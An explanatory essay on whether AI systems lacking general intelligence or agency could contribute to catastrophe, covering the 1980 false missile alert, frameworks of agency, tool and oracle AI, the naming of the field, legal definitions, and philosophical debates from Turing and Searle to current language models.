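# Can AI systems cause catastrophe without general intelligence or agency, and what does "intelligence" mean in AI?

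## The question and the terms it turns on

Artificial intelligence (AI) is the branch of computer science that builds systems to do work people do by thinking, such as recognising faces, translating, planning a route or writing a program. Researchers who study how AI might lead to a disaster have given much of their attention to machines that have abilities at least as broad as a person's and pursue goals their makers did not intend. Many systems lack the broad abilities, the goals, or both. Whether such systems could still contribute to very large-scale harm is a separate question that people often dismiss quickly.

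Some people dismiss the risk of AI catastrophe with one of two everyday claims: "it isn't really intelligent, so it can't be dangerous", or "it only answers questions, so it can't be dangerous". Both infer that a system is harmless because it lacks some property. This inference holds only if a system needs that property to cause harm, and everyday language makes it hard to tell which property is meant.

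### Four properties that come apart

The two claims involve at least four properties. Competence is how well a system does a particular job. Generality is how many different jobs it can do, including unfamiliar ones. Agency is, roughly, the degree to which a system chooses its actions for their consequences. Access is what its outputs can affect, directly or through the people who read them. Someone who says a system isn't really intelligent may mean that it does its job badly, that it has only one job, that it has no aims, or that it understands nothing. Someone who says a system only answers questions usually means that its access is limited, and is hinting that it lacks agency too.

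The computers that falsely warned the United States of a missile attack in 1980 had access but very little else. At about 2:26 a.m. on 3 June, a display at Strategic Air Command, the headquarters in charge of the country's nuclear bombers, showed two incoming submarine-launched missiles. Eighteen seconds later it showed more. The duty controller sent the alert crews to their aircraft and had them start the engines. *Recent False Alerts from the Nation's Missile Attack Warning System* (Hart and Goldwater, 1980), a report to the US Senate's Armed Services Committee, attributed the warning to one faulty circuit. The chip was worth 46 cents, according to the National Security Archive's *The 3 A.M. Phone Call*. It was in a device that put the results of satellite and radar analysis into messages and sent them out, but did none of the analysis itself. The messages had a space for the number of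 missiles, which normally held zeros, and the failed circuit replaced some of the zeros with 2s at random.

The two senators insisted that the country had not come close to nuclear war. Within minutes, officers at every command post had decided that the data were false because the satellites and radars showed nothing, the numbers did not fit any pattern a real attack would follow, and the data showed different attacks at different posts.

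A chess engine is nearly the opposite case. It plays better than any human being, and it chooses each move because of where the move leads, so it has a goal in a legitimate sense of the word. But it is competent only at chess and has no access to anything outside the game.

A protein-design model is a neural network that proposes sequences of amino acids likely to fold into a desired shape or bind to a desired target. It can outperform specialists at this task but is useless at most others. It has no preference about whether anyone makes the protein. Its output is a string of letters, and someone with a laboratory has to make the molecule. Whether that molecule is a medicine or a toxin depends largely on what that person asked the model for.

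A large language model is a neural network that developers train to predict text and then usually train further to follow instructions or carry out tasks. It has some generality, since the same model can draft a contract, repair a program and explain a tax form, though not equally well. Suppose a company runs two copies, one on an isolated test machine and one with the password to the accounts department's email. The copies have the same competence and generality, but only the one with the password can send a customer the wrong bill. Sienicki and Sienicki (2026) make the same observation about identical models in different deployments in *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?*. They add that even a text-only interface gives a system indirect influence once people rely on its recommendations.

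### What makes a system an agent

Much of the later argument depends on what "agency" means. In the classical account from decision theory, the study of choice, an agent acts as though it has beliefs, expressed as probabilities, and preferences, expressed as utilities, and it takes the action with the highest expected utility. No real system does this exactly. *The Scientist AI* (Fornasiere, Richardson and colleagues, 2026), from the safe-AI research organisation LawZero, therefore treats agency as a matter of degree. It bases agency on three pillars that also vary by degree: affordances, goal-directedness and intelligence.

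Affordances are the actions open to a system. A scale can only display a weight. A chess-playing robot can move pieces on a board, and a language model with an internet connection can send emails, query databases and run code. Affordances differ slightly from access, because access includes what other people do with the output. Like a scale, the warning computers of 1980 could do little more than display numbers. Those numbers had effects beyond the display because Strategic Air Command had a standing instruction to alert the bomber force on any indication of an attack. One remedy that Hart and Goldwater list changed that instruction so that, under most conditions, the duty officer had to compare the numbers with data coming directly from the sensors before doing anything.

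Goal-directedness is a tendency to favour behaviour that leads to some outcomes over others. Fornasiere and colleagues describe it as breaking a symmetry. The rules of chess allow either side to win, and a chess engine breaks this symmetry by favouring moves that lead to its own win.

Their other example, a classifier, is subtler and worth working through. A classifier is a program that assigns probabilities to labels, for instance "tumour" or "no tumour" for a medical scan. Developers commonly train it with log likelihood, which means that on each scan the penalty is minus the logarithm of the probability that the classifier gave to the correct label. Take a group of scans that look alike, of which a fraction p show a tumour, and let q be the probability of a tumour that the classifier reports for them. The average penalty is

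−p log q − (1 − p) log(1 − q),

which is lowest when q = p. Training therefore pushes the report towards the frequency in the data, whatever that frequency happens to be. Fornasiere and colleagues count such a classifier as having no goal.

Now suppose the developers double the penalty on scans that do show a tumour. The average penalty becomes

−2p log q − (1 − p) log(1 − q),

and its lowest point moves to q = 2p/(1 + p). Scans that show a tumour one time in three now get a report of one in two. The data did not require this. Somebody chose it, perhaps for the good reason that missing a tumour is worse than a false alarm, and on the LawZero definition the classifier now has a preference. It is a very thin one, with no planning behind it, and it shows how low the scale of goal-directedness starts.

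Language models are hard to place on this scale. A model that only predicts human text has no goal in doing so, but developers can easily give it one by training it to follow instructions, rewarding some outputs over others, or writing software around it that supplies an objective and carries out what the model proposes.

LawZero uses "intelligence" to mean the ability to acquire knowledge and use it, through learning, memory and reasoning. Researchers have proposed many rival definitions. LawZero's covers both competence and generality, so a system can be highly intelligent in one domain but not in others.

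A system is agentic to the extent that it scores high on all three pillars, and Fornasiere and colleagues hold that removing any one of them substantially reduces the associated risks. A highly intelligent system with strong goals cannot affect anything if it has no affordances, and one with wide affordances but no goals has no reason to use them in any particular way. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025), an earlier paper on the same research programme, credits the framework to the AI researchers David Krueger and Max Tegmark and makes the stronger claim that an AI system needs all three properties to pose the dangers the paper describes.

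Those dangers are mainly ones in which people lose control of an AI system, so the claim does not cover every kind of harm. LawZero's *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor* (Bengio, Richardson and colleagues, 2026) is limited in the same way. It presents a safety argument for a predictor without goals, but excludes honest mistakes and human misuse. A reader could therefore fully accept the three pillars and still think that a system missing one of them is dangerous in some other way.

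### Tools, oracles and boxes

People who want the benefits of AI without an agent on the loose have proposed several restricted designs, and the names for them overlap.

A tool AI works out information or plans and displays them, leaving people to act. *Superintelligence 16 tool AIs*, a reading-group post on Nick Bostrom's book *Superintelligence*, quotes a 2012 explanation of the idea by Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of the charity evaluator GiveWell. In his account, a tool and an agent both begin by calculating which action would maximise some parameter, given the data. The agent then takes that action, while the tool displays it along with its likely effects and the alternatives. Karnofsky's example was Google Maps, which scores possible routes and shows the best one to a driver, who is free to take another.

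*Thinking inside the box*, a 2012 paper by Stuart Armstrong, Anders Sandberg and Nick Bostrom, defines an oracle as a system whose only action is to answer questions. This definition limits what the system can do but not what goals it has, if any. *Superintelligence 15*, a post from the same reading group, summarises Bostrom as saying that an oracle could be a tool with no goals or a rational agent that can act only by answering. Bostrom counts the pocket calculator as a narrow oracle with superhuman ability.

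A boxed system is one that its operators have cut off from the world except for a narrow, monitored channel. *Safe Uses of AI Oracles* (Armstrong and O'Rourke, 2017) nearly merges the box with the oracle by using "Oracle" for a boxed system that can only send out answers over a single channel. But a system can be one without the other. A public chatbot that can only reply to its users is an oracle, though it is hardly boxed when millions of people read its replies. A program that writes and runs code on a sealed test computer does much more than answer questions, so it is boxed without being an oracle.

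Tool AI and boxing also rest on different assumptions about the system. Boxing is a precaution against a system that might try to escape. Karnofsky stressed that his tool was not "trapped", because as he described it, it has no motivations to restrain.

*Engineering the future*, a chapter of the physicist Anthony Aguirre's online essay *Keep The Future Human*, uses "Tool AI" more broadly, for any controllable system that does not combine high autonomy, generality and capability. This includes a program that bids in auctions by itself, which Karnofsky's definition would exclude because no person does the acting. Aguirre adds that being a tool does not make a system safe, and compares a chainsaw with a pet tiger. From here on, "tool AI" has Karnofsky's narrower meaning, which fits the claim that a system "only answers questions".

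### How much harm

The word "dangerous" is as vague as "intelligent". A chatbot might be able to cause accidents but not extinction, so whether someone is right to say it cannot be dangerous depends on which harm they mean.

A serious accident kills or injures people, or does great damage, but a company or a country can cope with it. A catastrophe is harm on the scale of mass death or the breakdown of essential systems across countries. An existential catastrophe is permanent, and Sienicki and Sienicki divide it into three endpoints. Human extinction means that no humans remain alive. Irreversible civilisational collapse means that people survive but have permanently lost the ability to preserve or rebuild a viable civilisation. Permanent disempowerment means that humanity has lost its influence over its own long-term course and has no realistic way of getting it back, though people may remain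 numerous and prosperous.

Evidence for a smaller harm does not by itself establish a larger one. A disaster that killed billions would still leave survivors, because people live in scattered places, depend on modern infrastructure to very different degrees, and can adapt. Anyone who claims a disaster would cause extinction has to explain why no one would survive despite these factors. Similarly, if a society has not recovered from collapse after a century, that does not prove it never will.

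Sienicki and Sienicki put the point as a piece of probability. Let C be a catastrophe of a specified kind in which AI plays a part, E any of the three existential endpoints, and Q the chance of avoiding all three once C has happened. Then

P(E) = P(C) × (1 − Q) + P(E without C).

If, to use invented numbers, C has a probability of 10 per cent and Q is 99 per cent, the route through catastrophe contributes 0.1 per cent. New evidence that doubled the probability of C would double that contribution to 0.2 per cent. It would not change Q, and settling most of the disagreement about extinction depends on Q. The last term is included because disempowerment could also come about without a disaster, through a long series of reasonable decisions to hand work over to machines.

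The false alert of June 1980 hurt nobody, so it would not count even as a serious accident. It is still good evidence that a device with little or no intelligence can set nuclear forces in motion. To conclude that the alert could have led to war, one would also need a reason to think that the officers on duty would have believed the numbers, and that night they did not.

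## How the field came to be called artificial intelligence

John McCarthy, then an assistant professor of mathematics at Dartmouth College in New Hampshire, chose the name "artificial intelligence" in 1955 for a summer research project. There were hardly any programs for it to describe at the time. People who object that AI "isn't really intelligent" are judging it by that name.

### The Dartmouth proposal

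McCarthy wanted ten scientists to work together on thinking machines for two months in 1956. Three others signed the proposal with him: Marvin Minsky of Harvard, who had built a machine that simulated learning in nerve cells; Nathaniel Rochester, who had helped design IBM's 701 computer; and Claude Shannon of Bell Telephone Laboratories, who had founded the mathematical theory of information. *A Proposal for the Dartmouth Summer Research Project on Artificial Intelligence* (McCarthy, Minsky and colleagues, 1955) was based on the conjecture that people can in principle describe every feature of intelligence so precisely that a machine can simulate it. It listed seven topics, including the use of language, networks of artificial neurons, self-improvement, abstraction and the role of randomness in creativity. The four thought a single summer might bring a significant advance on at least one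 of these problems.

The proposal contains no definition of intelligence. The roboticist Rodney Brooks points out in *The Origins of "Artificial Intelligence"* that it also gives no argument that machines can be intelligent, and that it introduces the new term without fanfare. It refers to simulating intelligence, which leaves open whether a machine that does so is intelligent, and philosophers have argued over that question ever since.

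The summer project produced little. The Rockefeller Foundation gave $7,500, half of what McCarthy remembered asking for, and the guests came at different times and mostly continued their own work. McCarthy's *The Dartmouth Conference* (1987), which he wrote from memory without checking documents, credits the project mainly with naming the field.

McCarthy had two reasons for choosing the name, neither based on a finding about what machines could do. First, he and Shannon had been collecting papers for a volume called *Automata Studies*, after the mathematical study of self-operating machines. Shannon wanted a modest title and ruled out any phrase that suggested machine intelligence. McCarthy found many of the papers pedestrian, so for the summer project he wanted to "nail the flag to the mast". Second, he wanted to avoid cybernetics, the mathematician Norbert Wiener's name for the study of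 control and communication in animals and machines. In a review of *The Question of Artificial Intelligence*, McCarthy wrote that he thought cybernetics concentrated too much on analog feedback, the kind of continuous self-correction that keeps a steam engine at a steady speed. He also did not want to have to accept Wiener as a guru or argue with him.

The main rival name came from Allen Newell and Herbert Simon, who brought to Dartmouth one of the only two projects with results from working programs. Newell (1984) recalled in *Introduction to the COMTEX Microfiche Edition of Reports on Artificial Intelligence* that they called their area "complex information processing". In an account posted on a blog as *Artificial Intelligence* (2010), Simon mentions a second candidate, "simulation of cognitive processes". A drawback of that name was that the dictionary also defines "simulate" as to counterfeit.

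The two men soon came to accept McCarthy's term. According to Brooks, they wrote in March 1956 that much of their work came "under the heading of artificial intelligence". By 1984 their own name for the field survived only in the title of a series of working papers, and Newell said he liked McCarthy's. McCarthy thought his term won because people came to value a name that expressed the field's long-term goal.

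### One name for many methods

The field kept its name as its methods changed. Early researchers worked on games, logic and typed arithmetic problems, partly because the computers of the time could barely sense or move anything. Their programs searched a branching tree of possible moves and replies for a good sequence of moves. Brooks describes this tree search as the key to almost all the early experiments. It is now an ordinary tool throughout computer science.

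Later, engineers built expert systems. For medical diagnosis, they wrote down what experienced doctors knew as facts and rules, and the program applied these to a patient's symptoms to reach a conclusion. In statistical learning, developers supply examples instead of rules. They might give a program thousands of emails that people have marked as spam or not spam, and the program adjusts itself until its labels match the people's labels. Language models learn in a similar way by predicting the next word of a text, but nobody has to label the examples because the text already contains the right answer.

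These methods have little in common, so a remark that is true of one can be false of another. For example, "it only follows rules that somebody wrote" describes many expert systems fairly but not a language model. *On AI vs/as cybernetics* quotes a 2018 passage by the machine-learning researcher Michael Jordan, who found it ironic that Wiener's programme now dominates under McCarthy's term, "artificial intelligence". McCarthy's approach emphasised logic, while Wiener's drew on statistics, pattern recognition and control theory.

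### The AI effect and its reverse

When a program does something that seemed to need intelligence, people often decide that the task never needed it. This is called the AI effect. In about 1970, the computer scientist Larry Tesler put it this way: "Intelligence is whatever machines haven't done yet". He complains in his online *CV* that people misquote him as saying that artificial intelligence is whatever hasn't been done yet. He was talking about people who define humanity partly by its unique intelligence, and so must find another word for anything that a machine or an animal turns out to be able to do.

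For example, most people once thought of computers reading printed text as AI, according to *What is AI?*, a post from the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD). The public no longer does, although the software still uses textbook AI methods.

When IBM's Deep Blue beat the world chess champion Garry Kasparov in 1997, critics said that it had won by brute force. That description did not make its moves any weaker, but the critics had a point. Chess had seemed a good test of intelligence because people who play it well can generally reason about other things too. Deep Blue could not, so its victory was a reason to think that chess was a worse test than it had seemed. Rejecting a test after a machine passes it becomes suspect when someone does so every time and never names a test that would count.

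Companies have the opposite incentive, since customers and investors will pay extra for AI. In March 2024 two investment advisers, Delphia and Global Predictions, agreed to pay the US Securities and Exchange Commission a total of $400,000 to settle charges that they had made false claims about their use of AI. Such cases are a good reason to distrust the label, but they show only that a particular product was ordinary software. Buyers who ignore the word "AI" still have to find out what the next product does.

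### Proposals to drop or deflate the name

Some critics think the name itself is harmful. Heimann (2022), in *Is AI intrinsically hyped?*, wonders how differently people would think about the field if Newell and Simon's duller phrase had been adopted. In *The AI Con* (2025), the linguist Emily Bender and the sociologist Alex Hanna go further and call "AI" a marketing term that doesn't refer to a coherent set of technologies. They prefer to talk about automation and say what is being automated. This is useful in practice because people are more likely to ask about mistakes and appeals when a system is called "automated screening of benefit claims" than when it is called "AI".

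In *Large AI models are cultural and social technologies*, a more theoretical paper published in *Science*, Farrell, Gopnik and colleagues (2025) argue that large models belong with writing, print, markets and bureaucracies, and that it is a mistake to see them primarily as intelligent agents. A market price condenses what many buyers and sellers know into one number, which other people can act on without knowing the details. In the authors' view, a large model does something similar with human culture. It condenses an enormous body of text, loses much of the detail, and lets people rearrange what remains. Someone who gets a chatbot's help with a job application is drawing on thousands of earlier applicants, and on the workers who rated the model's answers.

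In their account, intelligent agents can perceive and act on a changing world, revise their beliefs about it and come up with new goals. They hold that large models only sample and generate text and images, and that making the models bigger will not change this. Farrell and Shalizi, two of the four, return to the argument in *AI as Social Technology* (2026), which calls it a category error to see large models as self-motivated agents in the making.

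Farrell and colleagues write that thinking of the models as cultural technologies "increases rather than decreases their potential impact", because earlier cultural technologies helped to transform whole societies. They give the 2008 financial crisis as an example of what can go wrong. Central banks had reduced the financial economy to a few key variables and paid little attention to the housing market, where instability was building up. Those variables had no intelligence or goals, so people can reject the word "intelligence" altogether and still expect large-scale harm.

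Their account is weaker on agency. They rightly treat the workers' ratings as one more kind of human knowledge that goes into a model, but training on those ratings can also give the model a goal, in LawZero's sense of the word. Although "cultural technology" is a good description of what a model is made from, that origin does not limit what people can turn the model into.

Simon disliked the phrase "artificial intelligence", but he suspected that it would be easier to cleanse than to get rid of, and that people would in time hear it as an idiom. "Computer virus" has become one, and nobody thinks the virus is alive. *Intelligence is whatever machines cannot (yet) do* (2024), a post on a statistics blog, makes the related point that words get their meaning from usage and seldom from decree. A different name would not have made the founders less ambitious, since Newell and Simon used a more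 modest one while trying to get computers to play chess, prove theorems and learn. It is unclear whether the public would have expected less.

### Definitions in law

Legislators have kept the name but defined it without mentioning intelligence. The OECD chose to define an "AI system" rather than "AI" because a system is more tangible for policy to deal with. Its member countries approved a revised definition in November 2023, according to the OECD's explanatory memorandum (2024). The definition in Article 3(1) of the European Union's AI Act, which became law in 2024, is very close to the OECD's. The European Commission's *Commission Guidelines on the definition of an artificial intelligence system* (2025) divide the Act's definition into seven elements.

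| Element | OECD definition, 2023 | AI Act, Article 3(1) | How the guidelines read it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Machine | A machine-based system | Same | Any hardware and software that computes, even quantum or biological |
| Autonomy | Systems vary in it | The design allows for varying levels of it | Some independence from human involvement |
| Adaptiveness after deployment | Systems vary in it | A system "may" have it | Optional |
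| Objectives | Explicit or implicit | Same | A developer may code them in, or they may show only in behaviour |
| Inference | The system infers from its input how to generate outputs | Same | Indispensable; covers learning from data and reasoning from encoded knowledge |
| Outputs | Such as predictions, content, recommendations or decisions | Same | Four broad categories, with differing human involvement |
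| Influence | Outputs can affect physical or virtual environments | Same | Includes both robot arms and data flows |

The Act's definition and the OECD's current one differ only on autonomy and adaptiveness, where the Act keeps a phrase about design from the OECD's earlier version. The OECD's 2023 revision also removed the condition that humans define the objectives and added "content" to the list of outputs.

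No element requires a system to understand anything, to handle more than one task or to do its task well. The standard for autonomy is low. Even if a person types in every input, the European Commission counts the system as having some independence if it produces an output that nobody controlled manually or specified exactly. A program that only answers questions can easily meet that standard.

Inference is the main criterion separating AI from other software, since it excludes programs that only execute rules people wrote. The distinction is hard to apply consistently. The Commission's guidelines exclude long-established methods such as logistic regression, a standard statistical technique for estimating probabilities, and treat many years of use as a sign that a method is only basic data processing. This nearly makes the AI effect part of official guidance. The guidelines also exclude a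 chess program that uses minimax, which chooses moves by assuming the opponent will make the best reply, although they list search methods among the techniques of AI. The OECD, by contrast, discusses Deep Blue as an AI system. The Irish Council for Civil Liberties objected to the guidelines in *AI system definition guidelines fail to provide clarity* (2025), as soon as the Commission first published them that February. The guidelines are not binding, and only the EU's Court of Justice can give an authoritative interpretation.

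The European Commission expects the vast majority of AI systems that meet the definition to face no requirements under the Act, whose duties depend mainly on what a system is for and what it could do to people. The European Union's *Digital Omnibus on AI* amended the Act in July 2026. It kept the definition of an AI system but rewrote the definition of a "safety component". The new definition includes any component whose failure endangers people's health and safety, however simple it is.

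Calling a product AI therefore doesn't establish whether it is intelligent or dangerous. The guidelines list a spam filter that learned from labelled emails as an example of an AI system, and its worst mistake is usually a lost message. The device that caused the false missile warnings of 1980 did no analysis of its own, so it would not count as AI even without the Act's exemption for military systems.

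## Whether intelligence requires understanding

The legal definitions of AI leave out understanding, but many people consider it the main issue. When they deny that a chatbot is intelligent, they often mean that it does not understand what its sentences are about. Philosophers and mathematicians were arguing about this before the field had a name.

### Turing's imitation game

In *Computing Machinery and Intelligence* (1950), the mathematician Alan Turing replaced the question of whether machines can think with a game. He argued that if the ordinary use of "machine" and "think" fixed their meaning, an opinion poll could settle the question, which he considered absurd. In the game, a man and a woman exchange typewritten messages with an interrogator in another room, who has to work out which is which. The man tries to mislead the interrogator and the woman tries to help. Turing then gives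 the man's part to a machine and asks whether the interrogator goes wrong as often as before. In the simpler version now called the Turing test, a judge has to tell a machine from a person. Typing hides looks and voices, so the players compete only through what they write.

Turing conceded that a machine might do something that deserves to be called thinking and still play the imitation game badly, just as a man pretending to be a machine would be given away by his slow arithmetic. Success in the game therefore counts in a machine's favour, but failure is only weak evidence that it cannot think.

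Turing forecast that in about fifty years a computer with a storage capacity of about 10⁹ binary digits, or 125 megabytes, would leave an average interrogator with no more than a 70 per cent chance of identifying it correctly after five minutes of questioning. It took longer than that, but leading language models now reliably pass short controlled Turing tests, according to Millière and Buckner's survey *The Philosophy of Language Models* (2026). Turing also expected that by the year 2000 people would speak of machines thinking without expecting to be contradicted. Such claims are still disputed. When Jensen Huang, the head of Nvidia, announced in September 2026 that artificial general intelligence had arrived, the AGI Society's *Evaluating Recent Claims of AGI* (2026) pointed out that he had not specified a definition or a test.

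Turing answered nine objections, and several of them still come up in arguments about chatbots. Geoffrey Jefferson, a neurosurgeon, had said that a machine would equal a brain only if it wrote a sonnet because of thoughts and emotions it felt. Turing replied that by this standard nobody can know that anyone else thinks, so people politely assume that everyone does. He imagined an examiner asking the machine whether "a winter's day" would do as well as "a summer's day" in its sonnet. Turing thought Jefferson would stop dismissing the machine's answers as an easy contrivance if it could keep answering such questions sensibly. He accepted that consciousness is mysterious, but doubted that the mystery had to be solved before his question about machines could be answered.

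Another objection came from mathematical logic, which shows that for any given computer there are questions it cannot answer correctly. Turing answered that nobody had proved that people are free of such limits. Others said that a machine would never be kind, learn from experience, or enjoy strawberries and cream. He replied that they were generalising from the machines they had seen, most of which had one narrow purpose and very little memory.

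Ada Lovelace wrote in 1843 that Charles Babbage's planned mechanical computer could do only what people knew how to order it to do. Turing replied that machines often took him by surprise. He added that someone who teaches a learning machine will often be largely ignorant of what is going on inside it, as engineers who train neural networks today often are.

The other objections concerned souls, the continuous workings of nerves, the lack of complete rules for human conduct, and telepathy, for which Turing believed the statistical evidence was overwhelming. He also discussed the feeling that thinking machines would be too dreadful to be possible, and wrote that people who felt this way needed consolation more than refutation.

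### Searle's Chinese room

Thirty years later, the philosopher John Searle argued in *Minds, Brains, and Programs* (1980) that a machine could play Turing's game perfectly without understanding anything. He was arguing against what he called "strong AI", the claim that a computer with the right program literally has a mind. He did not object to "weak AI", which treats the computer as a useful tool for studying the mind. On the weak view, computers "just simulate thought" (*Chinese Room Argument*, Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy).

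Weak AI in this sense differs from narrow AI, which means a system that is competent in only one domain. Searle's distinction depends on whether a system understands, not on how much it can do. A program that outperformed every human at every task would still be weak AI if it understood nothing, and someone who believed that a chess program literally thinks about chess would believe in strong AI.

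His example was a program by Roger Schank's group at Yale that answered questions about stories. In one story, a man orders a hamburger, finds it burned to a crisp and storms out without paying. A reader asked whether the man ate the hamburger will answer no, although the story doesn't say. Schank's program could do the same because it had general information about restaurants. Its admirers claimed that it understood the story.

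Searle imagined himself in a locked room. He knows no Chinese, but people outside pass him three batches of Chinese writing and a set of rules in English for matching symbols by shape and choosing which ones to hand back. The people outside call the batches a script, a story and questions, and they call what he returns answers. With good enough rules, his answers are as good as a native speaker's. They also pass him stories in English and questions about them. His answers in both languages look equally good from outside, but he understands only the English stories.

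The argument has three premises and a conclusion:

1. A program works on symbols by their form alone. It has syntax.
2. To understand something is to grasp what it is about. Understanding needs semantics, or meaning.
3. Syntax is not enough for semantics. The man in the room has all the syntax and none of the meaning.
4. Therefore running a program is never enough, by itself, for understanding.

Searle thought that machines can think, because he regarded brains as machines that do, and he left open whether people could build a thinking machine out of something else. He claimed that the brain's physical powers matter, as physical powers do in other parts of biology. For example, nobody expects a computer simulation of lactation to produce milk. This claim conflicts with functionalism, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Chinese Room Argument* explains as the view that causal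 roles define mental states, whatever material plays those roles.

The systems reply, which Searle heard at Berkeley, is that the man is only one part of a system that also includes the rule book, the paper and the stored symbols, and that the whole system understands Chinese even though the man doesn't. Searle answered by supposing that the man memorises everything and works outdoors. The man then contains the whole system and still doesn't understand Chinese. Searle thought it followed that nothing in him does.

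That last step is open to doubt. A laptop's own software cannot read an old console's games, but the laptop can run a program that imitates the console and reads them. So a system may contain another system with an ability it lacks. Searle rejected a version of this reply because, he argued, the part of the man that handles Chinese would know only that one squiggle follows another. But whether that part understands Chinese is the point in dispute, so his opponents can fairly accuse him of assuming that the system doesn't understand, just as he accused them of assuming that it does.

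Researchers at Yale suggested putting the computer in a robot, with a camera for eyes and motors for limbs, to connect its symbols with things in the world. Searle first noted that this robot reply concedes that understanding takes more than handling symbols. He then imagined himself inside the robot. Some of the symbols he receives come from the camera, and some of those he hands back move the legs, but he doesn't know this and still sees only shapes and rules. This argument is less convincing than it looks because it again tests whether the robot understands by asking what the man inside it knows.

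Other critics proposed a program that copies every nerve signal in a Chinese speaker's brain. In reply, Searle imagined the man opening and closing valves in water pipes that stood in for the nerves, and argued that neither the man nor the pipes understood Chinese. By then the argument relied heavily on the reader's sense that certain kinds of things cannot understand, which might also rule out brain tissue.

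### Block's machine

Ned Block also thought that good conversation was not enough for intelligence, but for a different reason. In *Psychologism and Behaviorism* (1981), he started from a definition that a supporter of Turing might offer, that intelligence is the capacity to reply sensibly to any series of remarks. He then described a machine that has this capacity but, in his words, has "the intelligence of a toaster".

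Block describes a machine whose programmers list every conversation that people could type in an hour and keep those in which one party's lines all make sense. To give the machine a consistent personality, they might write its lines as Block's Aunt Bertha would have spoken them. When a judge types a sentence, the machine searches for conversations that begin with it, picks one at random and prints the second line. When the judge types again, it searches for conversations that begin with the three lines so far and prints the fourth. Any wit in the replies comes from the programmers. Block compares the machine to a man who plays two chess grandmasters at once by copying each one's moves against the other.

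Nobody could build this machine. With a vocabulary of 10,000 words, there are 10⁴ choices for each word, so the number of strings of only 100 words is

(10⁴)¹⁰⁰ = 10⁴⁰⁰.

The observable universe contains about 10⁸⁰ atoms. If every atom could store a whole conversation, the list would still fill 10³²⁰ universes. Most of the strings are gibberish, but even if only one in 10³⁰⁰ made sense, 10¹⁰⁰ would remain, which is still more than the number of atoms. Block considered a figure of 10¹⁵⁰⁰ for an hour's conversation, based on a hundred sentences with 10¹⁵ possibilities for each. He suggested restricting the judge to Basic English, which has 850 words, but that still allows about 10²⁹³ strings of 100 words. He also suggested storing the conversations as a branching tree, with one reply to each possible remark. If the judge types half of the 100 words, a tree for the full vocabulary still needs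 about 10²⁰⁰ branches.

Block replied that the machine only has to be logically possible. He was attacking a claim about what intelligence is, and one imaginable counterexample is enough to refute a definition. He concluded that whether behaviour is intelligent depends partly on how a system produces it. *Behaviorism and psychologism*, a later reply to Block, disputes this, arguing that the machine's linguistic behaviour, not its inner workings, shows that it lacks intelligence.

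A real chatbot that copes with long, open conversations can't be just a list of stored replies, because the list would be too large for any physical device to hold. It has to construct its replies from something far smaller. Good conversation is therefore evidence of some richer processing, even though it isn't what intelligence consists of. But it doesn't show how rich that processing is. Block thought that a mixture of some stored conversations and a bag of tricks might do as well as most people. In the 1960s Joseph Weizenbaum wrote a short program that imitated a psychiatrist by picking out words such as "father" and turning them into questions, and his secretary asked him to leave the room so that she could talk to it alone.

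Block's conclusion is more limited than Searle's. Block objected to one way of producing replies and accepted that a machine with real mechanisms for learning and solving problems could have an intelligence of its own. Searle's objection applied to any program, however it worked.

### Dennett's intentional stance

From the 1970s the philosopher Daniel Dennett defended an opposing view, based on prediction rather than the inner meaning that Searle required. He described three ways to predict what a thing will do. People can apply the laws of physics to its parts, which he called the physical stance. They can rely on what its makers designed it to do, as most people do with an alarm clock. Or they can treat it as having beliefs and desires and expect it to act rationally on them, which he called the intentional stance. Someone who plays against a chess computer cannot trace its circuits and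 has probably never seen its program, but can safely predict that it will take an undefended queen. For Dennett, a system whose behaviour people can predict reliably and in detail in this way really does have beliefs and desires, and there is no further inner fact to discover.

Searle thought that views of this kind imply that minds are everywhere. He singled out John McCarthy, who had written that even a thermostat can be said to have beliefs. Searle argued that a theory that attributes beliefs to a thermostat cannot distinguish minds from everything else.

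A follower of Dennett can answer that the intentional stance barely helps us predict a thermostat, because "it turns the heating on below 19 degrees" already predicts everything it will do, whereas the stance helps a great deal with a chess program. Block's machine is a harder case, since anyone who took the intentional stance could predict its replies as well as Aunt Bertha's. Dennett's followers can object that the machine is impossible. That defence works better for them than for the definition Block attacked, provided that they are offering an account of how to explain real systems and not a definition that must hold in every imaginable world.

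LawZero's definition of goal-directedness is close in spirit to Dennett's view. It can apply to a system whether or not the system means anything by what it does.

### The dispute over language models

A language model computes with numbers that stand for pieces of text, so Searle's argument applies to it as directly as to Schank's program. In 2020 Emily Bender and Alexander Koller gave the argument a new form, in which a very clever octopus listens in on a cable between two islands and learns to imitate one of the islanders who use it. Then an islander invents a catapult and describes it. Bender and Koller argue that the octopus cannot know what the message is about, because it has only ever encountered words. In *Does ChatGPT Have a Mind?* (2024), Goldstein and Levinstein criticise this argument. They find the case unclear, because a capable enough octopus might form hypotheses about the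 world that produces the messages, as scientists do about things too small to see.

They put more weight on experiments. One group trained a language model on lists of moves from the board game Othello, such as "F5 D6 C3", without giving it the rules or showing it a board. The model learned to produce legal moves. The group then trained a second, smaller program called a probe to read the state of the board from the model's internal activity. The probe classified each of the 64 squares as black, white or blank, and was wrong only 1.7 per cent of the time.

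A probe can pick up information that the model never uses, so researchers tested the Othello model by changing its internal activity to encode a different board. The model's next moves fit the changed board. This is good evidence against the idea that such models track only which words tend to go together. It would not have persuaded Searle, because the man in his room could follow rules for keeping a grid of squiggles that exactly mirrors an Othello board and still not know that he was playing a game.

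Goldstein and Levinstein conclude that language models represent the world, but they leave open whether the models have beliefs and desires. The answer depends on whether a model's outputs are stable enough to count as pursuing a goal, and they found the evidence suggestive but not decisive. *AI Wellbeing* (2025) is more confident about language agents, in which software uses plans and observations that a language model has written in English. It argues that many theories of belief and desire imply that such agents can have both. The exceptions are theories that tie belief to the particular way human psychology works.

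Cappelen and Dever (2025), in *Going Whole Hog*, go further than either. *Chatbots Output Meaningful (but Problematic) Language* (2026) quotes their thesis that ChatGPT is "a full-blown linguistic and cognitive agent", on a par with human beings. Much of their case is against bad sceptical arguments. They answer the claim that a chatbot is "just autocomplete" by pointing out that a hundred-dollar bill is woven cotton and linen and still has value. They also object to treating a chatbot's strange mistakes as proof that it has no mind, since nobody draws that conclusion about small children.

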